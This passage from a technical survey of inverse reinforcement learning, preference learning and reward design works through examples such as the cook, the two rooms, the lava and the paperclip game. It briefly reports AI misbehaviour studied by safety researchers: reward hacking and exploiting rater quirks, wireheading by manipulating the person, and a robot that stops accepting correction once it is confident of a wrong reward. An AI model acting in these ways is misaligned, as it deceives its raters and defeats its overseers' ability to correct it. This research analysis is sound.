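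A popular method, adversarial IRL, tries to learn which part of an agent's behaviour comes from the reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that even perfect training recovers only log π(a|s), which the observer could have estimated directly from the expert's choices. Splitting this into reward and shaping works only under four conditions:

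- the reward ignores actions
- the environment is deterministic
- the states are well enough connected, and the data cover them
- training reaches an exact equilibrium

The method therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as the calculation for the two rooms.

### The same problem in economics

Economists developed much of this theory separately, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In the model that John Rust introduced in 1987, a person always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a random amount that the person can see and the observer cannot, so the person's choices look random to the observer. If these hidden amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, each action has exactly the same probability as in the maximum-entropy model.

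Kang proves that the two models are equivalent once their units match. Inconsistent choices come from the agent's preference for unpredictability in one model and from the observer's ignorance in the other. Nobody could tell from a record of states and actions alone which model is correct.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar described the ambiguity in 2002, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues described it for IRL. They also proved that it disappears if the observer knows the reward for one action in every state, which economists call the anchor action. Suppose staying earns 0 in both rooms. For staying in A, the formula for the reward becomes

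0 = −1.61 + V(A) − 0.9 V(A),

so V(A) is 16.1. The same step for B gives 2.2, and the rewards for switching follow from these values. But if the observer assumes that switching earns 0, the result is very different. The last column of this table gives the chance that the agent chooses to stay once the door out of B jams.

| Assumption | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B | Stays if door jams |
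|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | 99.9999% |
| Switching earns 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 67% |
| Actions don't matter | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 50% |

All three rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because for any pattern of choices, some reward with that anchor can explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions even when the fit is perfect. Both claims are right, but the warning matters more to anyone using the reward in a new environment.

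The observer has to choose the anchor for a reason that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. In Kang's account of Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst takes its cost as given. For a cook scrambling eggs, it is harder to think of an action whose value to the cook is known to the observer in advance.

### Beliefs as well as preferences

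The calculations so far also assume that the agent knows how its world works. An agent might stay in B because it prefers B to A, or because it wrongly believes that the door is jammed and dislikes trying it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward, the agent's beliefs about transitions and its discount factor as one combined unknown. Behaviour provides far fewer numbers than are needed to determine all three. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the observer can then estimate from data.

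When the reward is obvious, the observer can infer beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a professional tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game on serve and 0 for losing it, then used the directions of the player's serves to infer how the player thought direction affected the chance of winning. Inferring beliefs and preferences together requires assumptions about both, for example that each follows a known formula with only a few unknown numbers. If the formula for one is wrong, the observer can draw wrong conclusions about the other. For example, an observer who wrongly assumes that a cook knows how hot the pan is may conclude that the cook likes burnt eggs.

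Researchers also usually assume a value for the discount factor. The survey cites 2024 work by Yao and colleagues showing that the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their shared reward and their discount factors.

### Rewards that change over time

What people want can change while an observer watches them. If the reward can differ at every step, the observer faces a new ambiguity at each one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by looking for the simplest explanation, under either of two definitions of simplicity.

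One is the reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and continues backwards to the beginning. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The other is the reward that combines the fewest features. The observer does not know these features in advance. For example, a cook might care about speed at first and texture later, and the reward at each step would be a weighted sum of the two. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard to do exactly, so the paper uses a standard approximation.

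These preferences are sensible when nothing else is available, but they are not evidence about the person. They would make someone who often changes their mind look steadier than that person is.

### More data and new surroundings

Real observers must estimate everything from a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly the estimates improve when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the error in imitating the expert and the squared error in the weights both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds on the imitation error shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore reduce the guaranteed imitation error to about a tenth of its previous value, rather than about a third. They also prove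 that no method can estimate the weights much better when the environment is deterministic and the model is correct.

This speed does not help with the ambiguity, because their measure of error in the weights does not count differences that don't affect behaviour. With more demonstrations, an observer could estimate more precisely how often the agent leaves room B, but could not determine whether it has the mild reward or the extreme one.

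In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that uses an inferred reward in a new setting. For example, a car might learn from drivers on a test track and then drive on city streets. The obvious method is to estimate the reward from the test track and then use it to train the car for the streets, but any error in the estimate carries directly into the training. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both settings together, which cancels this effect when the error is small. Other errors from limited data remain. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer.

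Both methods also need an anchor before they start. In the two rooms, changing the anchor raised the agent's predicted chance of staying from 67% to almost 100%, and better estimation would not reduce that difference. Hao and colleagues' method is an improvement for an observer who already has a good anchor.

### When any of the rewards will do

An observer can sometimes compare policies without knowing which of the rewards is the true one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits an agent's behaviour, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Choosing a different v changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

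An agent that starts in B can stay there for ever, or move to A and stay there. The mild reward gives these policies values of −2.2 and −16.1, while the extreme reward gives them values of 7.8 and −6.1. The difference is 13.9 in both cases. An observer can therefore use log π(a|s) as the reward and still compare policies correctly.

All the rewards that fit the original behaviour also give the same prediction for what the agent will do if it loses an option. Suppose someone bricks up the door out of B, so that the agent can no longer even try to leave. The agent will then switch out of A about 76% of the time, down from 80%. The jammed door was different because the agent could still try it, but doing so led somewhere new. So a company can predict how customers will respond when it withdraws a product, if the model of their choices is right and nothing else changes.

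Google Maps may be a favourable case of this kind. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. According to the dynamic discrete choice survey, the resulting routes were 16 to 24% better by the team's measure of quality. The recommended routes use much the same roads as the original trips, so the choice between equivalent rewards should matter little.

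Van der Laan and colleagues warn that changes in transition probabilities or discounting are generally not safe. Even when these change, the observer may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that explains expert behaviour in two environments will also train an optimal agent in a third. The condition depends on how the third environment relates to the other two, so the observer must know something about where the learner will work.

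A robot that learns to scramble eggs by watching a cook is unlikely to be in the same position as Google Maps. The robot has grippers instead of hands, so an action that works for the cook may have a different effect when the robot tries it. Two rewards that explain the cook's behaviour equally well could then train the robot to behave differently, and it might end up with scrambled eggs under only one of those rewards.

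## What can be inferred from people who make mistakes?

To infer a cook's reward from the cook's behaviour, an observer needs a rule that connects the two. In the maximum-entropy model, the rule is that better actions are more likely than worse ones. People systematically break this rule when they forget a pan on the stove, underestimate how long things take or keep habits they would like to lose. An observer who doesn't know which mistakes a cook tends to make has to infer both those tendencies and what the cook wants from the same behaviour.

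Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R), and includes every bias and lapse. The observer sees only π. If a cook burns the eggs every morning, the observer cannot tell from this behaviour alone whether the cook wants burnt eggs or keeps failing to cook them properly.

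| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: does what is best for the reward | Likes burnt eggs |
| Anti-rational: does what is worst for the reward | Hates burnt eggs |
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | None |
| Forgetful: aims for the best but loses track of time | Likes soft eggs |

All four explanations fit the mornings so far and predict burnt eggs tomorrow, though a friend of the cook would immediately choose the last one.

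### Any reward fits

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, which proves the claim. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible state, and the reward can still be anything. By contrast, jamming a door or finding a more impatient agent could settle which reward a maximum-entropy agent has, because the observer knew how that agent planned.

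The observer has no policy that guarantees low regret, which is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a robot does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The fruit-picking robot shows why. Starting in the near field, with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy returns 18 and the worst returns 0. A robot that stays in the near field gets 10, so its regret is 8. If the owner instead hates having fruit picked, all the rewards change sign. The same robot then gets −10 when it could have had 0, so its regret is 10. The two regrets add up to 18 whatever the robot does, so one of them is always at least 9.

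### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By this measure, the absurd explanations are very simple.

Any planner and reward that fit the cook together reproduce the cook's whole policy, so a program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent planner comes close to that limit, because its program is the policy plus a line or two to ignore the reward. A rational planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes needs only a few more lines.

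Simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite, because reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one inside the planner. For example, this reversal turns a forgetful cook who likes soft eggs into one who hates them but plans as if seeking what he hates.

The friend's explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe how the cook goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of every effect like this.

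This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has the correct explanation and can measure its length. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character. Even so, the obvious repairs fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks the absurd explanations above the correct one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the indifferent cook, but still allows a cook who is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

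### Assumptions that people share

The observer needs a normative assumption, a claim about what people want or what counts as a mistake that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. One example is "People do not generally aim for what they hate". Armstrong and Mindermann see the need for such an assumption as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

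The paper also contains a good reply to its own pessimistic conclusion. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. If researchers could find a small set of these assumptions and build them into a learner, it might be able to infer the rest from data.

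This reply works well for the burnt eggs, where nobody would seriously suggest that the cook is anti-rational, but less well where people's judgements differ. In a 1984 study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In such cases, an engineer who builds in shared assumptions has to decide whose to use.

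Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he would.

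One version of Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Seeing the algorithm would show whether Alice wants to win or lose, but only if the observer knew which quantity in it was the chance of winning, and the quantities in a brain are not labelled.

### Which errors in the model matter

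Any assumption about human choice will be wrong in some respects. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors lead to a wrong reward. They use two criteria for a correct reward: the weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

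| Assumed model | What the person does | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes actions with a probability that rises exponentially with their value | Weaker guarantee: any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely. Stronger guarantee: a wrong noise level only |
| Maximum entropy | Values unpredictability as well as reward | Stronger guarantee: a wrong weight on unpredictability only |

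In the Boltzmann model, a person values each action as though all their later choices will be perfect, while in the maximum-entropy model, the person takes the randomness of their later choices into account.

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If the observer thinks a cook is more careless than the cook is, all the inferred preferences are too strong by the same factor, so their order stays the same. An observer using the Boltzmann model can also be wrong about the shape of the randomness and still identify the best behaviour.

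The inference fails when someone's most frequent action is a mistake. For example, a smoker may want to stop but still light a cigarette most times one is available. Under all three models, the observer would conclude that this person prefers smoking, and watching for longer would only make the observer more confident.

### Small errors with large effects

The observer also has to assume a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if either is wrong. They wrote that if the errors are small, the inferred ranking of policies would "presumably be *similar*" to the true one.

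Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this can fail badly. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. Two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result on transitions to every policy that one could calculate from the values of actions under optimal behaviour.

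The two rooms from the discussion of ambiguity illustrate the problem. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and prefers room B. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91. One reward that then fits the agent's behaviour perfectly has a value function of 0 in room A and 1,000 in room B. This reward includes a term of −0.91 × 1,000 for arriving in B, whereas the correct discount factor would have given −0.9 × 1,000. The difference is an extra penalty of 10 each time the agent arrives in B, including each step it stays there.

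| Policy, starting in A | Value under a correct reward | Value under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −16.1 | −16.1 |
| Move to B and stay | −2.2 | −102.2 |

A robot that used the mistaken reward with the agent's real discount factor would keep the agent in the room it likes less.

The example depends on the very large value in room B. If that value were 10 instead of 1,000, the penalty would be 0.1 per step and the ranking would stay the same. An observer who could rule out extreme rewards in advance would therefore be much safer. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in some such way, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. They also note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 is optimistic.

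Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as bad. Under these models, if someone chooses tea over coffee 49.9% of the time instead of 50.1%, their inferred preference changes from tea to coffee. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this as a complete reversal even if the person hardly cares. This seems too strict, but an observer who doesn't know the noise level can't tell someone who hardly cares from someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

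These theorems concern the worst case and do not establish how often real inferences go wrong. Skalse and Abate recommend using inferred rewards cautiously and combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence.

### Asking people to compare

One other kind of evidence is people's opinion of what a machine has done. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it for tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Their system does three things at the same time:

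- the agent acts, and learns from the current estimate of the reward
- a person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better one in each pair
- a neural network, the reward model, adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit the person's choices so far.

To fit the choices, the system needs a model of how people choose. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total estimated rewards in the two clips. The model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

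P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

This is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, model from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The reward model's error on each comparison is the negative log of the probability it gave the person's choice, and training reduces the sum of these errors.

Suppose two clips show a robot scrambling eggs. The reward model gives the first clip a total of 1.0 and the second 0.5, so it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62. The person chooses the second, which the model had given a probability of 0.38, so the error is −log 0.38 = 0.97. Training then lowers the first total and raises the second, each by an amount proportional to 0.62, the probability the model had given to the clip the person rejected. With a step size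 of 1, the totals become 0.38 and 1.12. The model now gives the second clip a probability of 0.68, and the error falls to 0.39.

If many people compare the same two clips and 80% choose the second, the reward model fits best when the second clip's total reward is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the first's. The predictions depend only on this difference, so adding 100 to both totals would not change them. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

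The model can also allow for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The difference that best fits an 80% majority then rises to 1.61. This correction matters most when one clip is obviously better. If the totals differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the error is about 3 with the correction and 10 without it, which would shift the estimated reward a lot.

### How well comparisons work

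The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one that received the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than a standard learner that received the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking.

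People have to keep comparing clips of the agent's behaviour while it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. One agent playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. A person who saw clips of this could have corrected the reward model.

Developers of language models adopted the method on a large scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The reward model assigns a single score to a response, given its prompt. Training raises the score of the response people preferred relative to the one they rejected, using the same logistic formula. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier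 behaviour.

Developers still use comparisons, but for a narrower purpose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with an edition from November 2026) describes three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training: training on example answers, reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result, and learning from preferences, which mainly affects style and other qualities that are hard to measure. The model of human choice has changed little. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on robust preference learning, starts from the same Bradley–Terry formula for comparing clips, with a label of 0.5 for ties.

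That formula is a version of Boltzmann rationality, applied to clips instead of actions, and it has a similar weakness. It accounts for random mistakes, but a reward model trained with it learns consistent mistakes as if they were preferences. If raters can't see that the eggs in a video are raw underneath, the model will learn to give high reward to raw eggs that look cooked.

Disagreement between raters also makes their preferences harder to infer. The 80% majority for the second clip could mean that everyone slightly prefers it, or that four people in five strongly prefer soft eggs and the fifth can't stand them. The fitted difference is 1.39 in both cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent. It also warns that the trained models have an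 incentive to exploit quirks of the rating process. If the same raters judge the final model, high ratings show that it learned to please them, but not that their ratings capture what the researchers care about.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers also make mistakes when they write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it works there, so it is good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence about others.

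In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she doesn't consider lava. The robot then arrives somewhere with lava on the direct route.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote and w a candidate for the weights she really wants. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the environment she had in mind. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by what she really wants. Bayes' rule then gives

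P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of the candidate before the robot reads the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward she could have written, where φ stands for the features that each one would have led to. Some candidates would give almost any behaviour a high score. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this, so a candidate is favoured when Alice's reward does well under it compared with the rewards she didn't write.

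No behaviour in Alice's environment involves lava, so the lava feature is zero for every reward she could have written. The lava weight therefore disappears from both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w). The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before seeing Alice's reward, even if she gave lava a weight of zero.

Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10 and each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the route around the lava takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

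| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Around the lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that took Alice's zero literally would cross the lava, and so would one that maximised the average, because averaging discards its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it avoids the lava by going around it.

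They tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into known types, because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target.

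The method also helped with a form of reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, and the designer's reward happened to use only one of them. In the test, one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. OpenAI's boat race had a similar problem, because the boat could score points without winning.

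Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They think it should eventually ask the designer about cases like this. The method also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and a correct description of the environment the designer had in mind. It assumes that designers' errors are random. Alice's lapse is systematic, since she forgot lava altogether, but the method handles this particular lapse because its inputs include the environment she was thinking of. The tests used simulated designers.

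### When the person teaches

A person who knows that a robot is trying to learn from them can change their normal behaviour to help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game in which both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot should learn to help the person get what they want, rather than to want it for itself. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to bring that person coffee.

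In the main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot considers every value equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each item, worth only 1.00, the robot would infer that the person valued the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on the items they made themselves and gain 4.1 on those the robot made.

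For any θ, making one of each leads to a total value of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas the expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The best way to teach the robot is to perform the task slightly badly, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat as a mistake or misread as a preference.

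Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with several rewarding areas. An expert would go straight to the best area and stay there, which teaches the robot little about the rest of the map. Paths designed to teach passed through more of the good areas, and the robot did better afterwards in tests across 500 different rewards. The robot learned best when it assumed the person's choices were somewhat noisy. It learned nothing when it assumed they were random, and when it assumed they were perfect, too many rewards fitted the same path.

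Unlike a fixed reward, the game gives the robot a reason to ask questions and accept help. But it doesn't solve the problem of the planner, because a forgetful cook is no more predictable when teaching than when cooking. The calculation assumes that people know their own θ and teach optimally, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can program the human player to follow the agreed strategy.

The paper also proves that once the lessons are over and the robot has to act alone, it should maximise its average estimate of the reward. In the lava example, that average favours crossing. To avoid crossing, the robot would need to have learned about lava before its teacher left, or to have started out believing that unfamiliar ground is probably bad.

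### Finding the person inside the model

Steven Byrnes doubts that inverse reinforcement learning or its cooperative version is a step forward for the kind of AI that worries him most, a future system that learns roughly the way a brain does. He calls this a hot take and is not fully confident in it.

One of his objections is that the researchers in the paperclip game wrote down the symbol θ and programmed the robot from the start to treat it as what the person wants, whereas a system that builds its own model of the world from raw data would have a vast number of unlabelled internal variables. Somebody would have to find out which of them, if any, correspond to a person or to that person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann ran into the same difficulty when they tried to infer Alice's motives from her algorithm.

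Comparisons partly avoid this difficulty, because people judge what the system produces and don't have to look inside it. But the system then learns what people approve of when they see it, which may differ from what they want.

Byrnes also raises what researchers call the hard problem of wireheading, in which a system that learns its goal from a person might find it easier to change the person than to serve them. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a simple case in which an agent can replace a person's policy. If the person is not fully rational, an agent that knows their reward can always increase that reward by taking over their decisions. They call this "the darker side" of an argument that robots should sometimes disobey irrational people.

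A related objection is the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn from the correction what the owner wants. Once it has learned all that it expects to learn, it no longer has that reason. If its model of the owner's mistakes is wrong, it may by then be confident of the wrong reward and treat the owner's protests as more mistakes. Every model of human choice is wrong somewhere, so this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that uncertainty alone will keep a robot correctable.

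His other two objections are harder to assess. Byrnes guesses that algorithms compatible with these methods would be much less powerful than brain-like ones, but nobody can test this yet. He also questions whether a machine that learns and adopts one person's desires of the moment would do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

### Which wants to learn

Even a perfect method would need to know what it was looking for. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people value things in several ways, and asks which of them an AI should learn:

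- choices, and dispositions to choose
- attitudes such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good
- the values that the brain assigns to actions and outcomes without the person's awareness
- dispositions to respond to things as valuable, such as the innate reward function.

A person's choices and wishes can conflict, as they do in someone with an addiction who wishes not to want the drug. An assistant that learned from this person's choices would fetch the drug, while one that learned from their wishes would hide it.

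Butlin's test for a target is whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. The innate reward function does better on this test than one might expect. It is fundamental in that people learn their other values from it. A life full of innate rewards would contain food, good company and little pain. It might also contain knowledge and achievement, since psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers suggest that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

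There are three reasons for doubt. First, reward signals arise inside the body, so an AI might be able to produce a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly. Second, if reward is the same as pleasure, a life of pleasant illusions would also score highly. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good. One example is life in Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which supplies any experience a person wants. Third, people may not have a single reward function, because the brain seems to use several systems for learning values, and these might have different rewards.

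Relying on choices avoids the first of these worries but brings back the problem of the smoker who wants to stop. Relying on wishes or beliefs about what is good works better for the smoker, but people can be wrong about what would be good for them. An observer could know all four kinds of value perfectly and still not know which one the assistant should serve. Whoever builds the assistant has to make another normative assumption to settle that.

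## Can the writing of rewards be automated or left to the world?

In a 2023 survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards could have been better. A computer can also run this loop of writing a reward, training a learner on it, watching what the learner does, and changing the reward.

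### A loop around the learner

An automated search uses an outer loop to generate reward functions and an inner loop to train a policy on each one. It then keeps or discards each candidate according to a score. Singh and colleagues used this method to search for the optimal reward for their hungry and thirsty agents.

Suppose the owner of the fruit-picking robot has a program try three sizes of bonus for walking from the near field to the far one. The robot has a discount factor of 0.4 and gets a reward of 1 for each kilogram it picks. It can pick 1 kg per step in the near field and 2 kg in the far one. After training, each version of the robot works for 100 steps, starting in the near field.

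| Bonus | What the robot learns to do | Total reward | Fruit picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay in the near field | 100 | 100 kg |
| 5 | Walk to the far field and stay | 203 | 198 kg |
| 10 | Walk back and forth | 500 | 0 kg |

If the program kept the candidate that collected the most reward, it would choose the bonus of 10. It has to compare the candidates by how much fruit each one yields instead, so somebody has to choose fruit as the measure and weigh it.

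Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced Singh and colleagues' fixed list of candidates with genetic programming. This method scores a population of small programs, then alters and combines the best ones to make the next generation. Each program was a reward function, written in a language that can express any computation. As before, the score was the number of steps an agent spent without hunger.

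With hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved reward beat the best one on the fixed list, because its values were not limited to a preset grid. Niekum then added the agent's position as an input. The search lagged until about the tenth generation, then found a slightly better reward. Adding up to four random, irrelevant inputs slowed the search relatively little, which is encouraging because designers often don't know which facts matter. These are early results, though, and they come from one tiny simulated world.

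In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang searched for rewards in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each candidate assigned every region a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received for each step the ball spent there, so there were eight possible candidates. They started with three. After every million training steps, they tested the agents, dropped the worst candidate for each goal and added two new ones.

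The researchers supplied three goals, each with its own score. This table compares the winning candidates with rewards based directly on the game's points and with random play. The results are averages over eight tests of 100,000 steps.

| Goal and score | Regions rewarded by the winner | Winner | Points-based reward | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win: points scored | Behind the opponent | 337 | 361 | 64 |
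| Lose: points lost | None | 1,342 | 1,382 | 981 |
| Cooperate: steps per point | Behind the opponent, and between the paddles | 187 | 155 | 96 |

The search clearly helped only with cooperation, where it found a reward that Muszyński and colleagues think few people would have chosen. When the goal was to win, the evolved reward led to steadier progress but a slightly lower average. When the goal was to lose, the best-scoring reward was zero everywhere, so its agent learned nothing. That agent still lost more points than random play, perhaps because an untrained network tends to repeat the same move. The score measured only how badly the agent played, so an agent could score well without learning to lose.

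These searches look for one reward to use throughout training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) also considers rewards that change as the learner improves. In one method, an expert repeatedly examines the learner's current policy and picks the most "informative" reward, meaning the one that should help the learner most at that point. This speeds up learning. The reward must also be easy to interpret and must not lead the learner away from the original task. In another method, the agent adjusts its own extra rewards as it learns, without an expert.

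The expert in Devidze's work already knows the best policy, like an owner who uses the fields' true values as potentials. The agent that designs its own rewards does not, but it still has an original reward that defines the task. These methods make a known goal easier to learn, but someone still has to supply the goal.

### Language models that write reward code

Random changes to a program rarely improve it, so genetic programming needs a great many candidates. A language model can use what it knows about physics and programming to propose sensible ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the system that most later work starts from. It has four steps:

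- GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 reward functions in Python
- a reinforcement learner trains on each reward function that runs
- a fitness function supplied with the task scores the trained policies
- GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka writes 16 versions of the reward code in each round, goes through five rounds and repeats the whole search five times, which makes up to 400 training runs per task. Writing 16 versions at once guards against faulty code, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

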